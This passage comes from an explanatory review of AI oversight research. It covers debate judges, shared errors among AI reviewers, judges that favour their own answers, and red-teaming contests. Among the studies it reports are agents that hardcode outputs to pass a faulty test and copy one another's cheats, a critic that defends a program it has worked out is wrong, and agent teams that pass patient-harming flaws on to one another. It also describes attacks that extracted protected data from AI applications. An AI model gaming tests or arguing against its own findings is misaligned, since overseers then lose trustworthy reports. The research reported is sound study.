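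When Qwen3.5-35B judged the program alone, it retraced the examples in the problem statement, marked them all as correct in a table, and accepted the program. After the debate, it worked out the 2*n* − 1 limit, tried *n* = 3 with *s* = 3, and rejected the program. The critic supported the program throughout the transcript, although Elasky and colleagues credit its objection for the judge's change of verdict. While preparing its first speech, the critic worked out the limit and found that the program would wrongly accept *n* = 2 with *s* = 2. It then recalled an instruction not to change its position and defended the program anyway. This reasoning was left in the transcript, and the producer's next speech replies to it, so the judge could probably read it too. If the judge had relied on the critic's verdict without checking it, it would have accepted a faulty program.

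The failed case comes from the gpt-oss pair. The problem, *Blocked Points*, is to find how many points on a grid must be blocked so that nobody moving in horizontal and vertical steps can get from a point within distance *n* of the centre to a point farther away. The producer's program rounded *n* up to a power of two and multiplied the result by four. Elasky and colleagues report that the critic correctly objected that this fails at *n* = 0, where the answer is 1, but the judge dismissed the objection by citing a special case that the code didn't contain.

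The code in the transcript does contain it, and prints 1 when *n* is 0. The critic had objected to a different program, one that multiplies *n* itself by four. The judge noticed this and rightly dismissed the objection.

The program was still wrong, as the critic had said, but for a reason that nobody raised. The correct method is to multiply *n* by √2, round down, and then multiply by four. For *n* = 4 this gives 20, but the program prints 16. When the judge tested *n* = 10, it listed 64 as both the program's output and the expected answer, but the right answer is 56. The judge had tested the critic's claim, but it took the expected answer from the producer's formula without checking that formula.

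The scores don't depend on how anyone reads these two transcripts, but the rates of checking depend on similar readings. Claude Opus classified the judges' behaviour from the transcripts, and no person spot-checked its work. The fall from 67% to 16% is probably too large to be a result of misclassification, but it may have a more mundane explanation. In the *Blocked Points* debate, the critic's first message said only that it had decided to disagree, without giving reasons. If gpt-oss critics often did this, the judge had nothing to test until the speeches began.

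### One critique or several rounds

Stopping after the critic's first message worked as well as a full debate. In the three pairs that gained, the judge gave the same verdict either way in 94% to 99% of cases, and stopping early cost between a quarter and half as much as the full debate.

The judge could see the whole program or puzzle, so it could test an objection as soon as the critic made it. Later speeches rarely contained anything new to test, but they could still be persuasive. With Qwen3-4B as the judge, they changed 132 of 988 verdicts, 104 of them from rejection to acceptance, but its error rate barely changed. More text from the producer's side didn't substitute for a critic either. Elasky and colleagues added a second independent consultant on two of the code pairs, which made no clear difference for the larger Qwen pair and lowered the smaller one's score.

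This is weak evidence against longer debates in general. Several rounds are meant for arguments too long for the judge to check, and a contest program is short enough to judge without them. Elasky and colleagues also didn't train any models on the verdicts, and later rounds might be more useful in training.

### Judging objections to mathematics beyond the judge's ability

A judge that only has to rule on one objection at a time might not need to be nearly as capable as the producer. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a test on this idea in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*. They expect people will soon be unable to write reliable answer keys for testing leading models, so they count an answer as correct if no critic can convincingly show an error in it.

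Eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, wrote questions in 44 areas of mathematics and answered one another's. The model that wrote a question criticised the answers to it, and the two models could debate each criticism for up to five turns. The other models then voted on whether to uphold the criticism. If they didn't all agree, a person with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decided.

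Marro and colleagues then treated the judgments of GPT-5.4, which is stronger than all eight models, as correct. By that standard, GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but its verdicts on critiques matched GPT-5.4's 95% of the time. The other models' verdicts matched GPT-5.4's 88% to 96% of the time. Marro and colleagues conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them.

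The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because nearly all the objections were good. In the main experiment, the voting models upheld 566 objections and rejected 10, so a judge that upheld everything without reading it would have agreed with them 98% of the time. Marro and colleagues report F1 scores for the comparison with GPT-5.4, and each model's score is almost exactly what it would have got by upholding every objection. The result may show that weak models can recognise a good objection, but it is almost no evidence of whether they would reject a bad one, which a judge has to do if critics invent bugs as CriticGPT did.

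The debates may also have made the judges' work easier. The judges' instructions said that a concession by the producer confirmed the objection, so sometimes they only had to notice a concession. In one example, though, the producer admitted confusing two ways of measuring an operator's size, and GPT-3.5 wrote that the criticism was valid but still voted for the producer.

Because the stronger model, GPT-5.4, is the standard of truth, a mistake it shares with a weaker model counts as a success. Marro and colleagues partly address this by comparing the models' verdicts with people's, and report that all eight models agreed well with the people. Replacing the people with models also left the rankings of the eight almost unchanged. But people had decided only 61 claims in the main experiment, and the rankings used 1,897 results, so replacing them could hardly have changed much. The people could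 also consult language models, which makes them a less independent standard.

Another test looked for pairs of answers to the same question that contradicted each other even though both had survived criticism, since at least one must be wrong. GPT-5.4 found 160 contradictions among 3,779 pairs, and almost none between the four strongest models. This is reassuring about errors that only one model makes, but the test can't detect shared errors, because identical wrong answers don't contradict each other.

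Even program tests can be a poor standard of correctness. In an earlier experiment by Elasky and Nakasako, debate seemed to make a judge accept 90% of wrong programs, compared with 30% when the judge saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faulty tasks and tests. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including the first and last. A series from 1 to 10 January should therefore have ten days, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge reasonably accepted them, but the test marked them wrong. An automated review later flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

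### Marking the error as well as the answer

The critic in *Blocked Points* would have received full credit under an answer key that records only "right" or "wrong". *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides more detailed keys in five datasets, which cover medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the artificial language Lojban. Each dataset contains questions with long worked solutions. Experts have either confirmed that a solution is correct or marked the specific errors in its reasoning, so researchers can check whether a critic found the flaw or merely guessed that there was one.

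Models differed in how well they criticised these solutions, and Recchia and colleagues suggest having models that do poorly on a dataset judge more capable ones. This would give experiments a known gap between critic and judge, which is what mattered in Elasky and colleagues' five pairs. It would also extend the experiments to subjects such as medicine, where running a program can't settle a dispute.

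### From programs to research plans

Elasky and colleagues ultimately want judges for research proposals and experimental designs, but say their results don't yet show that critics would help with these. Marro and colleagues limit their method to fields in which a wrong answer has a *witness*, something that proves the error and that a judge can check by reading a short part of the answer. For example, the input *n* = 3, *s* = 3 is a witness against the tree program.

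Many flaws in research plans can't be confirmed from the text of the plan. If a study of black plastic utensils ignores the old televisions in the same homes, the omission doesn't make any sentence in the plan false. A critic can point it out, but the judge then has to decide, without help from the plan, whether homes with these utensils have more old televisions and whether that would matter.

Bad objections to a research plan are probably also harder to dismiss than bad objections to a puzzle answer or a program. Elasky and colleagues' critics wrongly objected in 1% to 2% of the puzzle debates, but in 3% to 11% of the code debates. They suggest that a false objection to a puzzle is hard to make plausible because the judge can compare it with several worked examples. A false account of what a program does can easily convince a judge that isn't running the program. In one case, a critic skipped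 a line that lowered a counter, reported the wrong output, and repeated the mistake after the producer had pointed out the missing line. A research plan has no worked examples and no program to run, and almost any study might have a hidden confound.

A right result can also hide bad reasoning. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's summary of the same work, describes trial debates on recent olympiad mathematics problems in which models reached correct final answers through steps that made no sense. A critic who exposed such a step would be right about the reasoning, but scoring against the answer key would count the objection as a mistake. The same problem arises in research, where a badly designed study can happen to reach a true conclusion.

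Before relying on a critic, Elasky and colleagues recommend taking a small sample of work whose quality is known, measuring whether the critic classifies it better than the judge does, and reading some transcripts to see whether the judge tests the critic's objections. For research plans, someone would first have to build that sample, which they could do by having experts plant flaws in sound plans or by collecting old plans whose flaws came to light later. Planted flaws are easier to obtain, but experts can plant only the kinds they already know to look for.

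## How far separate AI reviewers share the same mistakes

A company that has one AI model check another's work gets a second opinion only if the two models make different mistakes.

### Measuring the overlap

Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are usually right, so a high rate of agreement is weak evidence of shared mistakes. Researchers therefore compare that rate with the one they would expect from two independent models of the same accuracy. The table shows two hypothetical models that each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly.

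| | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 |
| Only the first right | 16 | 8 |
| Only the second right | 16 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 12 |
| Same result (both right or both wrong) | 68 | 84 |

*Error consistency* is the excess agreement divided by the largest excess possible:

(84 − 68) ÷ (100 − 68) = 0.5

A value of 0 means the models' successes and failures overlap no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they match on every question. Here the first model gets 20 questions wrong. If the second model were independent, it would get 16 of those right, but it gets only 8.

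Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that this measure counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they differ. That overstates the danger, because a reviewer who reaches a different wrong answer will at least notice a conflict. Their measure, CAPA, compares the answers themselves and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

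### More accurate models share more errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. On the second, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

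Goel and colleagues also found, in a study of 130 models, that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

Faulty answer keys might explain some of the overlap. When a key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are scored as sharing an error. Such questions make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent mistakes than of a weak one's. It is also uncertain whether the overlap has kept growing, because both studies used models available by mid-2025 and the later measurements are snapshots of newer models.

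### Nine judges worth two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A formula from survey statistics turns the number of judges, *k*, and their average correlation, *r*, into a number of independent votes:

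effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

For this panel, that is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a second collection of sentences, the panel did 6.5 points worse than its best member. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the first 1,000 items and were wrong on 9% of those. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous panel would almost never have been wrong.

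People often disagree about these sentences, so some "errors" may be reasonable minority readings that the models share. But when Kohli looked only at items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail on the same question. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), about two and a half times as many as the pairwise correlations predict. Voting or choosing between the models' answers cannot produce a right answer that none of them gave. Some of the 17 failures may come from mistakes in the answer key or the grading program, which would look the same in the data.

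### Judges that favour their own answers

Shared errors distort grades as well as votes. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark answers by 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers accounted for how accurate those models were. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored 51% and the smaller Qwen 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test graded with an answer key.

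The extreme case is a model judging its own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, collected answers from eight recent models to 620 questions that American doctors had asked in their work. The same eight models then ranked all eight anonymous answers to each question. To separate favouritism from quality, Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other seven did, by an average of 1.22 places.

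The bias became slightly weaker when the judges could see which model had written each answer, so recognising a name can't be the cause. A more likely cause is that a model uses the same knowledge to write and to judge. A model that has learned an outdated dosage will include it in an answer, and will find nothing wrong with it when judging. When a model and the other judges disagree about its answer, the comparison can't show which is right, since the model might occasionally identify a merit that the others miss.

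AI judges may also favour AI-written work over people's. Ansari and colleagues describe research by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026) in which AI judges preferred AI-written clinical answers to human ones. The preference seemed to depend more on an answer's length and language than on whether the judge could tell who had written it. In one experiment, some judges gave long answers high scores even when the answers belonged to unrelated questions.

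Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that researchers have often mistaken a model's ordinary judging errors for favouritism towards its own answers. A judge that couldn't answer a question may also be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, and will then sometimes choose its own wrong answer by accident. They tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On reading-comprehension questions, Llama-3.1-8B favoured the other model's wrong answers even more than its own. Only about half of the earlier findings they re-examined remained statistically significant. Some bias remained, including Gemma-2-9B's 23-point preference for its own inferior answers in a test of helpfulness.

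Their experiments used older and mostly smaller models than Ansari and colleagues did, so both results may be right. The distinction between favouritism and confusion matters because replacing the judge with an equally capable model from another company should help against favouritism, but a confused judge needs a more capable replacement.

### One accepted cheat can spread through a team

Agents that would make different mistakes alone can also come to make the same ones by reading each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was faulty, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a particular test. An agent could act honestly, by submitting a correct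 program that failed the faulty test or by stopping to report the problem, or it could cheat by writing code that returned whatever that test expected.

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams and showed them a record of their teammates' programs, each automatically labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. 94% of agents that saw a cheating program labelled "accepted" cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

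The label accounts for part of this effect. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. It remained common, probably because the record also showed agents how to pass a test that no program could pass without cheating.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each program and decided whether to accept it. It rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected programs stayed in the record, where other agents could copy them. Of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat there, 59 cheated too, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected programs would stop the cheating from spreading.

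Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came before the cheat was labelled as accepted. When a teammate posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the record showed a cheat without a label, compared with 82% if the cheat was already labelled as accepted in the record.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without any labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. In networks without warnings, the share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Warnings from planted honest agents held it to 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

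How far cheating spread depended heavily on the problem and the model. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem Vaid gave the networks. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in any condition, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Every task also had a test that honest work was bound to fail, which gives agents an unusually strong reason to copy a cheat. Still, if all the agents in a team had read the same record, counting how many approved of a solution would clearly be a poor way to judge it.

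### When every part has a reviewer and the whole has none

A team of agents can also miss a flaw because each one treats it as somebody else's job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour.

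Teams built less safe programs than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. How a model behaved when working alone, or in one kind of team task, was therefore a poor guide to how it would behave in another kind of team task.

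Adding reviewers didn't reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried dedicated reviewers, programmers who reviewed one another, and a manager who reviewed the work. A programmer couldn't finish a part until the reviewer approved it. Telling the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system didn't reliably help either.

Transcripts from the sepsis task suggest that teams did worse because their agents were less likely to run the complete program on real data, less likely to notice that it would harm patients, and less likely to try to fix the harm if they noticed it. Some passed the problem to another agent or explained it away. Across the models, single agents caught 24 points more sepsis cases than teams. The difference fell to 4 points after Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether an agent had tested the whole program, discovered harm and attempted a repair.

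The most effective single change was to appoint a safety lead, a programmer who was responsible for making sure the finished system met its safety goal and could edit any file. This raised the share of cases caught by 26 points over the ordinary team. Adding a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements raised the gain to 32 points and made it more consistent across models. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap. Unlike the reviewers, the safety lead was both responsible for the whole system and able to change it. Bank regulators similarly want reviewers to have enough standing to get things changed.

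These results don't prove that diffused responsibility caused the whole gap. Agents more inclined towards safety would probably test more, fix more and choose a more cautious program, and the same three behaviours explained the gap less well in the news task. The Claude model that classified the transcripts also had access to each program's results. "Safer" has a narrow meaning here, since a program that treated everyone would catch every case of sepsis but needlessly treat everyone without it. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's compromise as their standard, so the experiment shows how to make a team act more like one agent, which is useful only if that agent's judgment is good.

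### AI and human referees find different flaws

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 82 scientific papers, most of them from *Nature Communications*. The human reviews were the journals' original referee reports, and the AI reviews came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which reviewed the papers as first submitted. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms. A criticism passed if it was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence.

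GPT-5.2 scored 60% on a combined measure of those three qualities, compared with 48% for the highest-rated human referee of each paper. The other two models scored about the same as that referee. But pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human referees.

Some of that difference probably comes from the set-up. All three models used the same agent software and could list at most five criticisms, which would push them towards the same main points. Human referees wrote almost nine on average, and editors often choose referees with different specialities. Having each model examine a different part of the paper might reduce the overlap.

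About a quarter of the AI criticisms made a point that no human referee had made. On a separate measure, which must count matches more generously, an AI reviewer made 27% of the points a human referee made, about the same as another human did (26%). So one AI reviewer adds roughly as much coverage as another person would, including some points that people miss, but a second AI reviewer adds less.

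The scientists also identified 16 weaknesses that kept appearing in the AI reviews but not in the human ones. The models often lacked knowledge of normal practice in a narrow field, lost track of material across long papers and supplementary files, and treated minor issues as serious. These three weaknesses accounted for most of the incorrect criticisms. A panel of AI reviewers could therefore agree on an objection that a specialist would immediately dismiss.

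### How to get a more independent reviewer

The usual advice is to choose a reviewer from another model family, meaning a different developer's line of models, and this tends to reduce shared mistakes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI judges that check product data for online shops, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. The panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts beat its best member, but it was worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Adding a new prompt helped little compared with adding a new family.

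But using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared ten models on 62 tasks and found that Claude's and Gemini's errors were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12, while the models in the main cluster averaged 0.90 with one another. The two studies used different model versions and tasks, so an organisation would have to measure how much its reviewers' errors overlap on its own kind of work.

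Choosing a more accurate reviewer may also help more than choosing a more different one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models both accept the same false claim. They used *probes*, small programs that infer from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the mixed pairs did slightly worse than pairs from one family.

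The formula for correlated misses explains why the benefit is so small. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Using models that each accept 15%, with the correlation still at 0.36, lowers that share to 6.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. They ask two models separately about a claim and its opposite, for example whether 61 is less than 72 and whether 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses shared errors when both models reject the true claim and accept the false one, because those answers are consistent.

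A *fresh context*, meaning a new conversation without the earlier work in it, protects against influence from that work. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. However, a fresh context doesn't remove misconceptions that the model learnt in training.

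Hiding the first answer until the reviewer has produced its own prevents anchoring, which led reviewers in Zhang and Shrestha's experiment to abandon right answers. Hiding only the author's name isn't enough, as Ansari and colleagues' anonymous rankings show. Hiding the answer works best when there is a definite answer to compare. A reviewer of a research plan has to read the plan, but it could first list the problems it would expect any such study to face.

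*A human reviewer* offers the most independence in these comparisons. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three AI models' forecasting errors on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. Kohli estimates that ten people judging the sentence pairs would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, though this treats the people as interchangeable. People lose some of this independence if they read the model's answer first. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers, for example, became more confident in its mistakes. A company with little expert time could ask people to judge a small random sample without seeing any model's verdict, then use their answers to estimate how often its AI reviewers are wrong on the same items.

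## Red-teaming and other ways of asking people to attack a plan

Most of the experiments so far asked reviewers whether a piece of work was right. An organisation can also tell people to assume that a plan or system has a weakness and to find it.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice of asking people to attack a plan back hundreds of years, to warfare and religion. The Catholic Church, for example, appointed a "devil's advocate" to argue against candidates for sainthood. By the 1960s the US military used "red team" for people who modelled what the Soviet Union would do, while a "blue team" represented the United States. Computer security experts later adopted the term "red-teaming", and AI companies now use it for almost any organised attempt to make a model misbehave.

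Intelligence agencies have used outsiders in a similar way. In 1976 American officials gave a panel known as Team B the same secret material on Soviet forces that the CIA's analysts had used. Team B concluded that the CIA had badly underestimated the Soviet threat, but it exaggerated several Soviet weapons programmes. The panel was independent of the CIA, but its conclusion was predictable because the officials had chosen people already known for hawkish views.

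### Assuming that the plan has failed

Reviewers cannot hack a plan that exists only on paper, so they have to imagine how it could fail. In a *premortem*, a method popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. Suppose a hospital intends to move all its patient records to a new computer system over one weekend. The project leader asks the staff to imagine that it is six months later and the move was a disaster. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons. They then take turns reading out one reason each until they have heard them all, and the leader revises the plan.

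A nurse might write that the night shift never got its passwords, a problem a software engineer could easily overlook. Because people write before they hear anyone else's reasons, they are less likely to anchor on the first reason given. Junior staff can also criticise the plan without seeming disloyal, since the leader has asked them to.

Supporters of the premortem often cite a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. They asked people to explain events, and varied whether an event lay in the past or the future and whether it was certain or only possible. People gave more reasons when the event was certain, but moving it from the future to the past made little difference. The researchers counted and classified the reasons but did not test whether they were correct. Klein therefore overstated the result in 2007 when he wrote that, according to their research,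 imagining that an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes.

So the useful part of the instruction is probably saying that the plan *has* failed, rather than that it *might* fail, and this produces a longer list. The extra items could be real flaws or mistaken objections. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) later had people assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic, and found that a premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than ordinary criticism did. That is an improvement only if they had been too confident. Neither experiment measured recall (the share of real flaws that people found).

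### Sincere and assigned dissent

A group can also appoint a devil's advocate, a member who argues against the plan regardless of their own view. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether this works as well as having a member who actually disagrees.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one such experiment. Each participant discussed a compensation case with what seemed to be other people, but the experimenters had programmed those people's arguments in advance. Two agreed with the participant that the sum should be low. In some groups, a third argued for a high sum, either out of apparent conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The third person's arguments were identical in both cases, so any difference in the participants' thinking had to come from what they believed about the speaker.

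In an early comparison of devil's advocates with sincere dissenters, the devil's advocate mostly led people to find more support for the view they already held. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then looked at the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. They tried three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose real opinion nobody knew. The sincere dissenter did better than all three. Even the devil's advocate who agreed with the assigned position did worse, so assigning the role seems to weaken the effect of dissent.

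Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. She adds that a sincere dissenter can free others to think for themselves even when the dissenter is wrong. Team B's members were sincere too, so sincerity doesn't guarantee that a dissenter is right.

Assigned dissent may still be useful when nobody in the group disagrees. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a planning task. Some groups used a devil's advocate and others used *dialectical inquiry*, arguing for a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than the others but took longer. This experiment compared two kinds of assigned dissent, so it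 doesn't contradict Nemeth's. A manager who can find someone with real doubts about a plan should probably ask that person first.

### Running an exercise

Testers can attack a working system directly, which gives the organisers more to decide. In 2024 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran an exercise to test how readily language models repeat stereotypes about people in Asia. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (IMDA, 2025) describes their method. They recruited 54 experts from nine countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology. Before testing, the experts agreed on which kinds of bias mattered most in each country. They added caste to the standard categories for India and physical appearance for South Korea.

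The organisers then designed a scoring system that rewarded variety as well as the number of biased replies. The experts chatted with the models and flagged replies they considered biased. The models had code names so that a company's reputation wouldn't influence the experts. Trained annotators accepted or rejected each report using a written guide to what counted as harmful.

IMDA wanted measurements, and data for building automated tests. A company testing its own product also has to rank the accepted findings, usually by how much harm each could do and how easily somebody could cause it, then fix the worst ones and test again. Feffer and colleagues cover these later stages in a list of questions for organisers, such as who is in charge of a repair and how they will judge whether it worked.

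Repeating the original attack once isn't enough to show that a repair worked. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a second exercise in which the same message could make an application reveal protected data on one attempt and not on another. Suppose a flaw appears in 5% of attempts. Even if the repair did nothing, 20 retests would find no problem 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). A tester would need 59 clean attempts to bring that chance below 5%.

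### The public contest at DEF CON

In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, could try to make eight language models misbehave. In a White House statement, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) called the contest the first public event of its kind. Contestants typed ordinary messages and didn't need to write code. Michigan Public (2023) mentions a community college student who went to the convention for the contest. The organisers flew in 220 students from 18 states.

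According to *Generative Red Team Challenge*, the organisers' presentation of their initial data, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations on 21 challenges in two and a half days. They submitted 6,384 conversations in which they thought they had succeeded, and the graders accepted 2,702, or 42%. The organisers give the rate as 45%, which would be right if about 430 submissions were never graded.

ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports how often submissions succeeded on particular challenges. The conversation counts come from the organisers.

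| What the model had to do | Conversations | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Get a calculation wrong | 1,668 | 76% |
| Describe an invented place as real | 1,069 | 61% |
| Make up or misstate a law | 435 | 45% |
| Treat majority and minority groups inconsistently | 191 | 40% |
| Call one group of people less valuable | 773 | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

The contestants did best with obvious flaws, such as wrong sums. Several misinformation challenges also asked for false statements that anyone could check on Wikipedia. The lower rates could mean that models rarely excused atrocities, or that contestants and graders disagreed about what counted as an excuse.

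Non-specialists also found that the models often accepted a false assumption in a question and elaborated on it, a weakness that professional hackers might have considered too simple to try. By contrast, one well-known hacking trick failed in all 580 attempts. In a summary reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the organisers conclude that users may accidentally mislead a model with false assumptions.

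These percentages don't measure how safe the models were. Contestants chose which challenges to try, and the most popular one, extracting a hidden credit card number, drew 12 times as many conversations as the least popular. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied systems with extra layers of protection. The figures also count accepted reports, not repairs.

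The next year's contest at DEF CON connected reports more closely to a response. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes the contest as less flashy and more procedural. Participants tested one open model, OLMo. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), they had to show that the public needed to know more about the model's purpose, abilities or hazards. A panel from OLMo's safety programme judged the reports, decided what to change in the documentation, and paid for the successful ones. Changes to the documentation warn users about a flaw but do not remove it.

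### What outsiders can find that insiders miss

Large numbers of testers help most with flaws that are rare but easy to recognise. If each tester independently has a 1% chance of finding a flaw, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 will find it. But if each has only an hour, all 300 will probably miss a flaw that takes a month of expert work to expose. Feffer and colleagues found that crowds usually had 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to stick to harms that were easy to produce, while two companies mentioned six or seven months of testing before release.

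Outsiders can also know things that the company's staff don't. In Singapore's first exercise, 69% of the accepted findings came from conversations in regional languages and the rest from conversations in English, though IMDA notes that the testers' fluency affected these shares. In the second exercise, getting protected data out of one application took over an hour in English, but a simple question in Khmer worked at once. A skilled team that spoke only English could have missed this. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes how Microsoft recruits for such knowledge through an alliance with universities, researchers and regional experts.

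Formal expertise may matter less for flaws of this kind. After the 54 experts finished, IMDA ran the first exercise again online with 308 participants. Annotators accepted 1,887 of the online participants' 3,104 reports (61%), compared with 1,335 of the experts' 2,209 (60%). The experts' reports were no more reliable, but each expert found about 25 accepted flaws on average, compared with about 6 for each online participant. The comparison is rough, because the online group could test whenever they liked over 12 days and may have included specialists.

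Organisers can also choose testers through a contest. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe an American exercise in 2024 that was open to any resident aged 18 or over. The 457 people who enrolled tried to get harmful advice from a meal planner, factual errors from a travel guide and spoilers from a film guide. The organisers then picked the team for a second exercise from the 30 highest scorers. They selected people by performance rather than credentials, as did the machine-learning conference that chose student referees by their trial reviews. Prize money can also attract skilled strangers. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes for getting past the safeguards of leading companies' models.

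Red-teaming can harm the people who do it. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), students at South Korea's regional universities, a stereotyped group, tested models for prejudice against their group. They became more distressed, more conscious of stigma and less proud of their group. Most failed at first but improved quickly after their first success, and 70% found the 45-minute session too short.

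### Searching for a flaw that someone has planted

Unlike such contests, an *auditing game* can measure recall, because one group hides a flaw in a model and another looks for it.

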